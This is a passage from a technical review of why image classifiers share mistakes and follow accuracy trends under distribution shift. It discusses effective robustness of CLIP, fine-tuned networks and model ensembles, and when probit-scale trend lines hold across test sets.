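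The four models in the last row differ a great deal, so the row's high values may not be due to the training data alone. A vision transformer first trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of the usual ImageNet training set, disagreed with the ResNet-50 on only 12.5% of the images. The high values come from CLIP and ALIGN, which learned to match web images with their captions. These two models differ from the ResNet-50 in objective, architecture and settings as well as data. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues acknowledge this overlap between their categories, and note that the models with the most disagreement tend to differ in both objective and data.

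How a model produces its final answer may also matter. Two of the models in the last row were *zero-shot* classifiers, which compare a picture with the names of the classes, without any training on ImageNet's labelled pictures. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues also list results for versions with a final layer fitted to ImageNet. For BiT, a network trained on hundreds of millions of labelled photographs, they list one version that maps its original labels to ImageNet classes and another trained further on ImageNet.

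The next table compares these versions, each paired with the ResNet-50. Each ratio is again the pair's dominance probability divided by its value for independent errors. For a retrained ResNet-50, the ratio is 0.23.

| Model | Accuracy without ImageNet labels | Ratio | Accuracy with ImageNet labels | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, small | 63.3% | 0.45 | 75.7% | 0.45 |
| CLIP, large | 76.6% | 0.60 | 85.0% | 0.34 |
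| ALIGN | 75.5% | 0.62 | 84.7% | 0.37 |
| BiT | 65.6% | 0.54 | 82.9% | 0.36 |

In three of the four cases, the version that learned from ImageNet labels is much closer to being ordered with the ResNet-50, but the small CLIP model shows no such change. ImageNet's labelling habits may cause part of the similarity, for example where two classes overlap and the labellers consistently preferred one. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels, because the versions that learned from them are also more accurate.

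Disagreement between classifiers matters more for the accuracy trend when it is concentrated in certain kinds of picture. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues found that the small CLIP model did better than the ResNet-50 on classes of human-made things, while the ResNet-50 did better on animals and other natural classes. A shift towards pictures of furniture and tools would therefore favour CLIP. Networks that differed only in architecture also had their own strengths, but these did not divide between human-made and natural classes, so a change in class proportions would be less likely to move those networks off the trend.

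Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues averaged the predictions of the ResNet-50 and the zero-shot ALIGN model and reached 83.4% accuracy, although neither model exceeded 76.5% alone. If the models had been ordered, with the stronger one right on nearly every image the weaker one got right, the weaker one could have corrected almost none of the stronger one's errors.

### The order in which networks learn

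Networks could end up making the same mistakes because they learn images in the same order. If every network learned the same images first and stronger networks got further, a stronger network's errors would be a subset of a weaker one's. Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall (2019) tested this in *Let's Agree to Agree* by following groups of networks throughout training, including 27 ResNet-50s, 22 AlexNets and 6 DenseNets on ImageNet.

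At each stage of training, researchers recorded the share of networks in a group that classified a given image correctly. After the first few passes through the training data, most images had a share close to 0 or 1. If the networks' errors had been independent, the shares would have clustered around the average accuracy. As training continued, images moved from shares near 0 to shares near 1 and seldom moved back.

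Hacohen and colleagues averaged each picture's share over the stages of training to get an *accessibility score*, which is high if networks learn the picture early. They then calculated the correlation between the scores from different groups of networks on the ImageNet training pictures:

| Groups compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50 and other ResNet-50s | 0.99 |
| ResNet-50 and DenseNet | 0.97 |
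| ResNet-50 and AlexNet | 0.87 |

The correlation is high even for networks of very different accuracy, such as AlexNet, which misclassified about 45% of images at the end of training, and ResNet-50, which misclassified 24%. When the two architectures had the same accuracy during training, there were few images that only one of them classified correctly. After AlexNet stopped improving, ResNet-50 first learned the images that only AlexNet had classified correctly, then learned images that neither had.

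This is close to the nesting that Mania and Sra assumed, but the method makes the nesting look neater than it is for single networks. Hacohen and colleagues compared the majority vote of all the ResNet-50s with that of all the AlexNets, and voting cancels much of the random variation from training, as averaging did for Yan and colleagues. Accessibility scores are also averages over many networks, so a correlation of 0.99 between two groups doesn't mean that any two ResNet-50s learn in almost the same order.

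Hacohen and colleagues also tested whether the shared order depends on networks seeing the same training pictures. They divided the training set of Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing, into 60 separate parts of 1,000 pictures and trained 100 networks on each part. The accessibility scores on the common test set were almost perfectly correlated between parts. So, at least for this simple task, networks don't need the same training pictures to share an order. They may still need pictures from the same source, since all the parts came from one dataset.

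Networks learned images in largely the same order even when the architecture was drastically simplified. Hacohen and colleagues removed all non-linear operations from a small convolutional network, which lowered its accuracy on five kinds of small mammal from 56% to 43%. The ordinary network first learned roughly the same images as the simplified one, then learned others that the simplified one never did.

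### When the shared order disappears

Hacohen and colleagues made the shared order disappear without changing the network by giving each small-mammal picture a random label. The networks still learned all the training labels, but in different orders. Having the same architecture and training pictures is therefore not enough to produce a shared order. The labels also seem to need a regular relationship to the pictures.

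Even with regular labels, networks learned in different orders when classifying artificial striped patches by colour and angle, or when separating points drawn from two overlapping normal distributions. On the patches, some of the usual pattern returned on the test set by the end of training, but the networks learned the points almost independently of one another. Baek and colleagues' exact probit lines come from a similar setting, but Hacohen and colleagues didn't test their networks under a shift, so we can't say whether those networks would also fall on a line.

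The shared order in which neural networks learn images must depend partly on how the networks learn, as well as on the images. Hacohen and colleagues also trained AdaBoost, an older method that builds a classifier by combining many weak ones, on CIFAR-10. Its learning order had a correlation of only 0.35 with a convolutional network's. When AdaBoost used features from a network already trained on ImageNet, its accuracy rose sharply but the correlation fell to 0.05.

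However, models that learn pictures in different orders can still have the nesting that matters for the accuracy trend, because nesting only requires the stronger model, once trained, to get right nearly everything the weaker one does. The convolutional networks had also learned most of the pictures that AdaBoost got right. This may help to explain why older methods can follow the same CIFAR-10 trend as neural networks.

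The shared order could also weaken on pictures unlike those in the training set. Hacohen and colleagues ran the 27 ResNet-50s on random noise, artificial images from a generator, photographs of indoor scenes and ordinary ImageNet pictures. The networks chose the same label more often when the pictures were more like the training data. Most of these pictures didn't belong to any ImageNet class, so the test measures agreement on labels rather than shared mistakes. Still, the result is a reason to check similarity on the shifted test set as well as the original one.

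### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have varied the data and the architecture separately and then counted shared mistakes on natural photographs. The closest recent work keeps the data fixed and changes the architecture, but it uses more specialised tasks.

*Ten Architectures, One Error* (2026) compares ten model designs on hyperspectral images, which record many wavelengths of light at each pixel. The models classify each pixel in areas separate from those used for training. The sets of pixels misclassified by two models had an average overlap of 0.471, which rose to 0.537 among the four strongest models. In one run, all ten models misclassified the same 1,779 pixels.

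In 83% of the wrong answers on these pixels, the model labelled a class 8 pixel as class 15, and the reverse mistake was rare. The shared errors are therefore much more likely to come from the data than from ten separate architectural weaknesses. But all ten models learned from the same labelled areas, so this result doesn't show whether the two classes are hard to distinguish in general or only from this training sample.

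*When AI and Experts Agree on Error* (2026) reports a similar result for pictures of skin. Every model misclassified the same 823 pictures, when chance would predict between 0 and 3. That prediction assumes that all pictures are equally likely to be misclassified, so the test shows that some pictures are harder than others, but not why. The study therefore also had dermatologists assess the difficult pictures, and its full title attributes the errors to ambiguity in the images. People don't share a network's architecture or training settings, so errors that people and networks both make are better evidence for a cause in the pictures than errors common to several networks.

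A larger group of studies compares networks' internal features, or *representations*, and reaches conflicting conclusions about what makes them similar. *The Triangle of Similarity* (2026) finds that architecture is the main predictor of how similar two networks' representations are. In *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025), by contrast, all the self-supervised models form one group regardless of architecture. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024), which studies 64 vision models, also finds that the training objective is the main factor.

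*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (Mahner, Lam and Pereira, 2026) broke down the representations of 162 models into simpler dimensions and looked for those that recur across models. Differences in architecture, objective, training data and size didn't explain which dimensions were widely shared.

These conflicts are less of a problem for the accuracy trend than they might seem, because similar representations don't guarantee similar mistakes. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues compared a common measure of representational similarity with error consistency for six models and found that the two weren't well correlated. A transformer and a ResNet can organise their features differently and still misclassify the same images.

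### Weighing the possible causes

Among ordinary image networks, architecture seems to matter least of the three candidates. In the comparison by Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues, retrained networks still agreed more than chance would predict, and changing the architecture removed only about an eighth of that excess agreement. This is probably an overestimate, because networks with different architectures usually also had different training settings. The AdaBoost result suggests that using a neural network rather than another kind of method matters more, at least for the order in which examples are learned.

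Networks trained on separate samples from one source learned to classify the test images in nearly the same order, so they don't need to share training images to learn in a similar order. The source may matter a great deal, since the models trained on web images and captions disagreed most with the ResNet-50. But those models also differed in their training objective and their use of ImageNet labels, so nobody has shown that the source alone caused the disagreement.

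The "something else" that Mania and Sra left open probably includes the difficulty of the pictures. Models with very different designs get the same large groups of pictures right or wrong, and the shared order in which they learn pictures disappears when the labels have no relation to the pictures. But Hacohen and colleagues found that the same picture could be easy in one dataset and hard in another, depending on the other pictures and classes the network had to learn.

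The most plausible explanation is therefore that neural networks err on the same images because they learn similar classes from similar natural images, and that their architecture and random starting values change this only moderately. To isolate the effect of the data source, researchers could train the same architectures on two independently collected datasets with the same classes and objective. If networks trained on the same dataset made more similar errors than networks trained on different datasets, the data source would be responsible for the difference.

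## Models that leave the trend: CLIP and partly fine-tuned networks

If shared mistakes keep classifiers on the accuracy trend, a classifier that leaves the trend should make different mistakes. Mania and Sra pointed out that a more robust model must lie off the line of its predecessors and closer to the diagonal, where accuracy is the same on both test sets. A few models do, including CLIP and large networks partly fine-tuned on a new task, and Andreassen and colleagues counted the mistakes these models make.

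### How a model can get above the line

If a new model N matches the accuracy of a standard model S on the original test set, and S lies on the line, then N's effective robustness, $\rho(N)$, is N's accuracy minus S's on the shifted test set. This difference equals the share of shifted pictures that only N gets right minus the share that only S gets right. On the original test set these two shares are equal, and each is the pair's dominance probability, $D$.

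If $D$ is zero, N and S correctly classify exactly the same original pictures. With the ImageNet parameters, closeness then limits N's lead to 1.6 percentage points.

N can get further ahead if it errs on different pictures and the shift favours the ones that only N gets right. Closeness allows this up to a limit that grows with $D$:

$$\rho(N) \le (\delta_1+\delta_2)D + 2(\nu_1+\nu_2) = 0.69D + 0.026.$$

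Closeness can also fail when pictures are of a kind that is rare in the original set. For example, N and S could make the same mistakes on every photograph but differ greatly on pencil sketches.

### Robustness gained before fine-tuning and lost during it

*Fine-tuning* means training a network further on a second collection of pictures. Andreassen and colleagues fine-tuned six ImageNet networks, from AlexNet to a wide ResNet, on CIFAR-10. They also fine-tuned several BiT networks, which are large ResNets, on ImageNet. Some of the BiT networks had first been trained on JFT, Google's internal collection of 300 million pictures. After every pass through the training data, they measured accuracy on the original and shifted test sets.

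The pretrained networks rose above the line, peaked, and had returned to it on CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2 by the end of training. Networks with the same designs but random starting values stayed near the line throughout, so partial training alone does not make a network robust. A half-trained network without pretraining behaves like a weaker finished network, as we'd expect if networks learn to classify images in the same order.

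Larger networks and larger, more varied pretraining datasets generally gave higher peaks, although the smallest BiT network was an exception. The last dataset used before fine-tuning also mattered. BiT networks pretrained on ImageNet-21k and then on ordinary ImageNet peaked about one point lower on CIFAR-10.1 than those pretrained only on ImageNet-21k.

Part of the rise comes from the definition of effective robustness. Andreassen and colleagues fitted the ImageNet trend with the logit, $\ln(x/(1-x))$, which has much the same effect as the probit:

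$$\operatorname{logit}\beta(x) = 0.9225\,\operatorname{logit}(x) - 0.4896.$$

By this formula, a perfectly robust model, with no drop in accuracy, would have an effective robustness of 2.5 points at 10% accuracy, 12.9 at 60% and 7.7 at 90%. Even this model would seem to gain robustness and then lose it as its accuracy rose. Andreassen and colleagues therefore also divided each network's effective robustness by that of a perfectly robust model at the same accuracy, and this share mostly fell during fine-tuning. The networks seem to get their robustness from pretraining and gradually lose it during fine-tuning.

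The same loss occurs in networks that can classify ImageNet pictures before any fine-tuning. *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2021) lists accuracies for several of these zero-shot models. BASIC, like CLIP and ALIGN, learned from images and captions. The JFT transformer learned only from labelled pictures, and Wortsman and colleagues matched its labels by hand to 973 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. We calculated the table's effective robustness (ER) values, in points, from the formula above. Accuracies are in percent.

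| Model | ImageNet, zero-shot | ImageNetV2 | ER | ImageNet, fine-tuned | ImageNetV2 | ER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ViT-B/16 | 68.3 | 61.9 | 6.5 | 81.3 | 70.9 | 0.5 |
| CLIP, ViT-L/14 | 76.6 | 70.5 | 5.8 | 86.2 | 76.8 | −0.1 |
| ALIGN | 76.4 | 70.1 | 5.7 | 88.2 | 80.1 | 0.4 |
| JFT transformer | 72.9 | 66.1 | 5.7 | 85.4 | 77.6 | 1.8 |
| BASIC-M | 81.4 | 74.1 | 3.6 | 86.2 | 77.8 | 0.9 |
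| BASIC-L | 85.6 | 80.5 | 4.5 | 87.5 | 79.8 | 1.1 |

All but one of these models became more accurate on ImageNetV2 after fine-tuning. They lost effective robustness because their accuracy on ImageNet rose more. The values for the fine-tuned models are slightly less certain, since most of these models are more accurate than any in the testbed used to derive the formula.

The JFT transformer is as far above the line as ALIGN, so a model can leave the trend without training on captions. Andreassen and colleagues found the same with a BiT network whose JFT labels they mapped to ImageNet classes. It matched CLIP's effective robustness at an ImageNet accuracy about five points lower, and they concluded that much of CLIP's robustness comes from zero-shot use.

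The researchers also tried to preserve effective robustness during fine-tuning. Fine-tuning an ImageNet-trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 reduced its ImageNet accuracy from 69% to 39%. Mixing ImageNet images into the fine-tuning data kept that accuracy at 63%, but the model still lost its effective robustness on CIFAR-10.1.

### The mistakes of models above the line

Andreassen and colleagues then compared four models with the ImageNet testbed: a large BiT network at its peak of effective robustness, the same network at the end of fine-tuning, a small zero-shot CLIP model, and the same CLIP model with a final layer fitted to ImageNet's labels.

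The BiT network at its peak effective robustness and the zero-shot CLIP model had higher dominance probabilities than the testbed models have with each other. By the end of fine-tuning, the BiT network had lost most of its effective robustness, and its dominance probabilities were similar to those in the testbed. So far, these results match what the similarity explanation predicts.

Closeness, by contrast, still seemed to hold, since 99.8% of the three-model events were inside the band that Mania and Sra had drawn. If Andreassen and colleagues used all 67 of Recht and colleagues' models, adding four more gives 342,930 events, of which about 690 were outside the band. The Fisher vector model that Mania and Sra omitted would account for at least 666 of these, leaving very few for CLIP and BiT.

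The band is wide enough that an effect inside it need not be small. The measurements by Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues imply a dominance probability of about 10.7% between a large zero-shot CLIP model and an equally accurate ResNet-50. This means that only CLIP is right on about 10.7% of ImageNet pictures, and only the ResNet is right on another 10.7%. If these shares became 14% and 8% on ImageNetV2, both changes would be within the limits set by closeness, and CLIP would gain a six-point lead, about the size of its effective robustness.

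The robust models also correctly classified some pictures that every testbed model misclassified. These pictures made up 4.8% of the ImageNet validation set, or about 2,400. The most accurate effectively robust model got 237 of them right, or 10%, and zero-shot CLIP got about 8% right. The 237 pictures came from 198 classes, with at most three from any one class. Andreassen and colleagues looked at all 237 and saw no pattern.

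These pictures make up less than 0.5% of the validation set, too few to explain a lead of several points on ImageNetV2, so most of the lead must come from pictures that some testbed models also get right. Andreassen and colleagues infer that robust models differ from other models in which pictures are difficult for them, and suggest that this difference comes from pretraining on pictures unlike those in the fine-tuning set.

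The 237 pictures help rule out a less interesting explanation. Andreassen and colleagues point out that choosing at random, for each picture, between a weak model's answer and a strong model's gives an effectively robust classifier. Its accuracies lie on the straight line between the two models' points, and the fitted trend curves below that line.

A mixture that uses PNASNet half the time and pure guessing the other half scores 41.5% on ImageNet and about 36.2% on ImageNetV2, where the trend predicts 30.9%. Its effective robustness is 5.3 points, almost as much as CLIP's, although it recognises nothing that PNASNet doesn't. Its dominance probability with an ordered model of the same accuracy would also be high, at about 21%.

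A model can therefore have both high dominance and high effective robustness without any new ability. But this mixture would get almost none of the 2,400 pictures right, since PNASNet misses them all and a guess is right once in a thousand tries. CLIP and the BiT network must be doing something else, at least in part. Random mixing also can't produce a model with both high effective robustness and very high accuracy.

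### A model on the line that still errs differently

The fourth model, CLIP with a final layer fitted to ImageNet's labels, is less consistent with the similarity explanation. Its effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was about zero, yet its dominance probabilities were still higher than those of standard models. They were even slightly higher on average than those of the fully fine-tuned BiT network, which kept about one point of effective robustness.

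The small CLIP model that Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues measured follows the same pattern. After learning from ImageNet labels, it had a dominance probability of about 8% with a ResNet-50 of similar accuracy. By the bound above, such a model could be up to 8 points above or below the line.

A model whose mistakes differ from those of standard models can leave the line, but it won't necessarily do so. The shift must also favour the pictures that only this model gets right over those that only a standard model gets right. If both sets grow by the same proportion, the model stays on the line, however large the two sets are.

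This also limits what the comparison of the four models can prove. The zero-shot CLIP model, the BiT network at its peak and the refitted CLIP model are all dissimilar to the testbed, but the first two are above the line and the third is on it. Dominance on the original test set can't distinguish them, so to explain the difference we'd need to know which pictures each model gained or lost and how common those pictures are in ImageNetV2.

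When Wortsman and colleagues fitted a new final layer to the larger ViT-L/14 model, its accuracy rose by 8.6 points on ImageNet and by 5.3 on ImageNetV2, or about 0.6 points on ImageNetV2 for each point on ImageNet. Along the testbed's line, the same rise on ImageNet corresponds to about 1.3 points on ImageNetV2 for each point. This suggests that the new layer mostly improved answers on pictures that did not become more common under the shift.

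In this experiment, CLIP's image encoder, which turns a picture into features, stayed the same. Andreassen and colleagues also trained only the final layer of their pretrained BiT networks. Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 therefore depends on the final layer as well as the features, since a different final layer on the same features can remove it.

Andreassen and colleagues suspect that CLIP's dominance stays high because of its captions or its training objective, but their experiment can't separate the effects of these from the effect of the pretraining images.

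Fine-tuning the whole network makes the outcome even harder to predict. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP's ViT-B/16 model for ten passes through the training data at each of two learning rates, which control the size of each adjustment. The two resulting models differed in accuracy by 0.3 percentage points on ImageNet but by as much as 8 points on shifted test sets. ImageNet accuracy is thus a poor guide to which fine-tuned CLIP model will be more robust.

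### Different sources of pictures, different lines

The pretrained models in these comparisons differ from the testbed models in several ways at once. In *Quality Not Quantity*, Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) isolated the effect of one difference, the source of the training pictures. They trained CLIP models with the same ResNet-50 image encoder on pictures and captions from Flickr, Shutterstock, Reddit, Wikipedia and two general web collections, LAION and Conceptual Captions. They varied the number of pictures and the length of training to get models with different accuracies, and so a separate line for each source.

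On ImageNetV2, all six sources gave the same line. On three other test sets they gave different ones, and no source was best everywhere:

| Test set | Most robust source or sources |
|---|---|
| ImageNet-Sketch, drawings of ImageNet objects | Shutterstock |
| ObjectNet, objects in unusual positions and settings | Reddit |
| ImageNet-R, paintings, sculptures and other renditions | LAION, Conceptual Captions, Shutterstock |

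If two of these models have equal accuracy on ImageNet but different accuracy on sketches, they must misclassify different sketches, though they may still misclassify the same ImageNet photographs. Training data with many drawings can teach a model to recognise drawings without changing which photographs it gets wrong, and in that case closeness fails rather than similarity. The separate lines are therefore weaker evidence for the similarity explanation than they first appear.

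Training on less data from the same source lowers a model's accuracy along its trend line but doesn't move it off the line. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* cites experiments in which models trained on random subsets of one training set differed in accuracy but not in effective robustness. According to Nguyen and colleagues, the same study attributed CLIP's robustness mainly to the variety of its training images, not to the captions or the training objective, but it compared only two datasets.

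A later paper, *Interpreting CLIP* (2023), supports this. It reports that zero-shot CLIP models trained on any of six large web collections were robust to ImageNet shifts, while CLIP models trained on ImageNet-Captions, which pairs ImageNet pictures with captions, were not. Zero-shot use is therefore not enough to put a model above the line, though Andreassen and colleagues found it important. It seems to preserve the robustness a model has gained from training on a broad source of pictures, and a model trained only on ImageNet has little robustness to preserve.

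Nguyen and colleagues found that training a model on two sources averages their strengths rather than combining them. With 7.5 million pictures each from Flickr and LAION, the line fell between the lines for the separate sources. Using all 30 million pictures from both sources gave almost the same line. When they kept the total fixed and changed the proportions, the line moved smoothly from one source's line to the other's.

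Averaging the outputs of two separately trained models had the same effect. When the two were weighted equally, the combination fell on the line of a single model trained on an equal mixture. The same was true for six models, each trained on one of the six sources. Researchers can therefore estimate a mixture's line without training a model on it, but not how far along the line such a model would be.

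Two papers from 2024 examine in more detail how CLIP's robustness depends on its training data. *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)* tested models on separate visual factors, such as shape and pattern. CLIP models from two training collections formed distinct trends on every factor, and neither collection was better on all of them. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* trained CLIP on different selections of images. The selection changed effective robustness on sketches and other artistic styles but barely changed it on the photographs in DomainNet, which shows the same kinds of object in several styles.

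### Which test set counts as the original

These comparisons all measure robustness relative to ImageNet accuracy, which can bias them because ImageNet pictures resemble the training data of standard models more than they resemble CLIP's. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) compares models trained on ImageNet with models trained on YFCC, a collection of Flickr pictures. The YFCC models seemed more robust when ImageNet was the original test set, but the ImageNet models mostly seemed more robust when YFCC pictures were used instead.

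For example, suppose an ImageNet-trained model scores 80% on ImageNet and 60% on YFCC, a YFCC-trained model scores 60% on ImageNet and 80% on YFCC, and both score 50% on a third test set. With ImageNet as the reference, the YFCC-trained model looks robust because it scores lower on ImageNet but equally well on the third test set. The ImageNet-trained model looks robust for the same reason when YFCC is the reference.

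Some of the loss during fine-tuning probably has the same cause. Training on ImageNet raises a model's score on the test set used to predict its accuracy under shift, so any improvement specific to ImageNet raises the predicted accuracy without raising the actual accuracy.

This is a serious objection to calling CLIP robust in general, but a less serious one to the similarity explanation. That explanation concerns a fixed pair of test sets and implies only that, if closeness holds, a model far from their line must make different mistakes.

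### Combining models with different mistakes

Different mistakes are useful when we combine models, whatever causes them. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues combined ALIGN with a ResNet-50. Wortsman and colleagues averaged the outputs of zero-shot CLIP with those of two separately trained convolutional networks, EfficientNet-B6 and the larger EfficientNet-L2. The last column gives the average accuracy on ImageNetV2, the three test sets in the previous table, and ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassifies.

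| Model | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | Five shifted sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ViT-L/14, zero-shot | 76.6 | 70.5 | 73.3 |
| EfficientNet-B6 | 86.5 | 77.7 | 62.3 |
| CLIP and B6, equal weights | 86.2 | 78.7 | 75.9 |
| EfficientNet-L2 | 88.3 | 80.8 | 71.5 |
| CLIP and L2, equal weights | 87.4 | 80.6 | 78.8 |
| CLIP and L2, three quarters on L2 | 88.6 | 81.6 | 76.5 |

Each combination did better on average across the shifted sets than either of its members. The equal combination with B6 gained 13.6 points over B6 alone and lost only 0.3 points on ImageNet. Little of this gain came from ImageNetV2, where accuracy rose by one point.

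Differences in the models' confidence may explain this. Wortsman and colleagues compared zero-shot CLIP with a version that had a final layer fitted to ImageNet. The fitted version was more confident on ImageNet, and the zero-shot version was more confident on shifted pictures. When the two disagreed, the combined answer therefore followed the zero-shot model more often on every shifted set except ImageNetV2, the one most like ImageNet.

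These gains are consistent with Nguyen and colleagues' finding that combinations dilute robustness. On ImageNetV2, the equal combination of CLIP and B6 has an effective robustness of about 1.8 points, between CLIP's 5.8 and B6's 0.4. It is more accurate than either model but closer to the trend than CLIP is.

Wortsman and colleagues averaged the parameters of a zero-shot model and its own fine-tuned version, which gives a single network that takes no more compute to run than either original. When the two were weighted equally, the combined ViT-L/14 model scored 86.8% on ImageNet and an average of 76.9% on the five shifted sets, compared with 86.2% and 68.6% after ordinary fine-tuning. Averaging the parameters kept some of the robustness at high accuracy, which none of the methods that Andreassen and colleagues tried had done.

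### Whether pretrained models share a new line

Wortsman and colleagues describe the zero-shot models as following a line of their own, and the accuracies on ImageNetV2 fit this description well. Five of the six zero-shot models in the first table recover between 45% and 50% of the accuracy drop that the old trend predicts, while BASIC-M recovers only 33%. Models trained on the six data sources that Nguyen and colleagues tested also shared one line on this test set. On sketches and renditions, the models don't share a line, because each model's position depends on its training pictures.

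These measurements are from 2021 and 2022, so they don't show whether the vision models of 2026 follow the same line. The closest recent evidence is about fine-tuning. In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a vision transformer, pretrained on ImageNet-21k, in seven ways on one DomainNet style at a time. Its accuracy on the other styles closely followed its accuracy on the style it was learning, but its resistance to adversarial changes rose early in training and then fell.

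This agrees with Andreassen and colleagues' observation that accuracy on both test sets rises during fine-tuning. But it describes one pretrained network, and without a trend line fitted to standard models, we can't tell whether that network was ever above it.

If shared mistakes also explain the zero-shot line on ImageNetV2, then CLIP, ALIGN and the JFT transformer should be nearly ordered among themselves. Their dominance probabilities with each other should be much lower than with standard networks of similar accuracy. Andreassen and colleagues' comparison included only two models well above the standard networks' line, too few to test this. If the zero-shot models err as differently from each other as they do from the testbed, the shift would have to explain their common line.

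## The same models on other test sets

When researchers run the same trained models on several shifted test sets, any difference between the trends must come from the pictures, or from how well the pictures suit particular models. The ImageNetV2 variants are the simplest case, because Recht and colleagues drew them from one pool of candidates and changed only the rule for selecting pictures. Changing the rule moved the trend line up or down but had little effect on how straight it was.

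### Harder pictures or different ones

Accuracy can drop because the new pictures are harder or because they differ from the ones the models trained on. *Harder or Different?* (Lu et al., 2020) raised this question and introduced CIFAR-10.2, another rebuilt version of the CIFAR-10 test set. Miller and colleagues examined the question with networks trained on ImageNet but never on CIFAR-10. They matched ImageNet's classes to the ten CIFAR-10 classes by hand, so that more than 100 breeds counted as "dog", and ran the networks on both test sets without further training.

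The ImageNet networks formed their own line, closer to the diagonal than the usual one but still below it. These networks have no special tie to the old test set, so they should have done equally well on both sets if the old pictures were easier only for models trained on CIFAR-10. Miller and colleagues conclude that part of the drop comes from training on CIFAR-10 and part from the new pictures being harder for current methods, which they say agrees with the earlier work. The new pictures are not notably harder for people, who do about equally well on both sets.

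When Miller and colleagues fine-tuned ImageNet networks on CIFAR-10, the networks returned to the usual line, as they did in Andreassen and colleagues' experiments. Networks trained from scratch on ImageNet pictures of CIFAR-10's ten classes were above the line, but closer to it than the networks that had learned all of ImageNet's classes.

### Strong and weak trends

Miller and colleagues trained about 3,000 models and tested them on many pairs of test sets. The table shows how well a line on the probit scale fits some of the results.

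| Training pictures | Shifted test set | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a rebuilt test set | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | STL-10, another benchmark | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, pictures from ImageNet | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | Artificial fog | 0.990 |
| CIFAR-10 | Changed brightness | 0.940 |
| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian noise | 0.44 |
| FMoW, satellite pictures | Later years, worst region | 0.984 |
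| iWildCam, wildlife cameras | New cameras, pretrained models | 0.881 |
| iWildCam, wildlife cameras | New cameras, models trained from scratch | 0.536 |
| Camelyon17, tissue samples | New hospital | 0.40 |

The CIFAR-10 rows are the most useful because they draw on one testbed, although the number of models varies between rows. $R^2$ values from different testbeds are harder to compare because $R^2$ depends on how widely the models' accuracies vary. The same residuals give a lower $R^2$ when all the models are about equally accurate.

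The size of the accuracy drop doesn't determine how well a line fits the accuracies. CINIC-10 replaces every picture with one from another source and still gives an almost perfect line, while Gaussian noise keeps the original photographs and gives a poor one. The type of corruption doesn't determine the fit either, since many corruptions gave straighter trends for ImageNet networks than for CIFAR-10 networks.

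A change to the original test set can also weaken the trend. An early version of iWildCam randomly divided pictures from the training cameras between the training set and the original test set. These cameras shoot in bursts, so some test pictures were nearly identical to training pictures. A later version divided the pictures by date. The shifted test set came from other cameras in both versions, but the trend was much weaker with the early split. The fine-tuned models had similar accuracies on the original test set but very different accuracies on the shifted one, so they formed a nearly vertical line when plotted.

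Miller and colleagues attribute most of this to the split, although they also changed a few training settings. Near-copies of training pictures in the test set would explain it, because a model can classify them correctly by memorizing the training pictures, which doesn't help with pictures from a new camera.

### Why Gaussian noise breaks the line

To explain the poor fit on noisy pictures, Miller and colleagues used a simple mathematical model with two classes. Each picture is a list of $d$ numbers, normally distributed around $\mu$ for one class and $-\mu$ for the other, with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction. The shift multiplies $\mu$ by $a$ and $\sigma$ by $c$, and also moves $\mu$ a distance $b$ in a random direction. For any linear classifier chosen without knowledge of that direction, the two accuracies satisfy

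$$\left|\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_Q) - \frac{a}{c}\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_P)\right| \le \frac{b}{c\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\varepsilon)}{d}}$$

with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. The classifiers therefore lie near a probit line of slope $a/c$. With $d = 3{,}072$, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 picture, $b/(c\sigma) = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the bound is about 0.05. That is roughly one percentage point at an accuracy of 84%.

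The line appears because a random direction in a high-dimensional space is almost perpendicular to the one direction that a linear classifier uses, so the random part of the shift barely affects any classifier. This argument does not require the classifiers to share mistakes, so here the shift alone produces the trend.

The argument fails if the spread differs between directions and the shift adds the same amount of noise to every direction. Suppose a picture consists of two independent measurements. The first averages 2 in one class and −2 in the other, with a standard deviation of 2. The second averages 0.5 and −0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.5. A classifier that uses either measurement alone is right 84% of the time.

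If we add noise with a standard deviation of 1 to both measurements, the classifier that uses the measurement with the wider spread still scores 81%, but the other drops to 67%. If we instead scale the noise to each measurement's spread so that both variances double, both classifiers drop to 76%.

Miller and colleagues tested this prediction on real networks. They ran the same CIFAR-10 models on pictures with ordinary Gaussian noise and on pictures with noise of similar strength whose covariance matched that of CIFAR-10 pictures, so it varied across pixels in the same way. $R^2$ was 0.44 with the ordinary noise and 0.93 with the matched noise. This is some of the best evidence for the role of the shift, because the models, the original pictures and the approximate amount of noise stayed the same.

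Both of Mania and Sra's conditions fail in the example with two measurements. The classifiers' errors are independent within each class, and the share of pictures that only the first classifier gets right rises from 13.4% to 26.7%, while closeness with the ImageNet parameters would allow at most 20%. Miller and colleagues measured neither condition on the real noisy pictures and left open whether the conditions could distinguish the shifts that give lines from those that don't.

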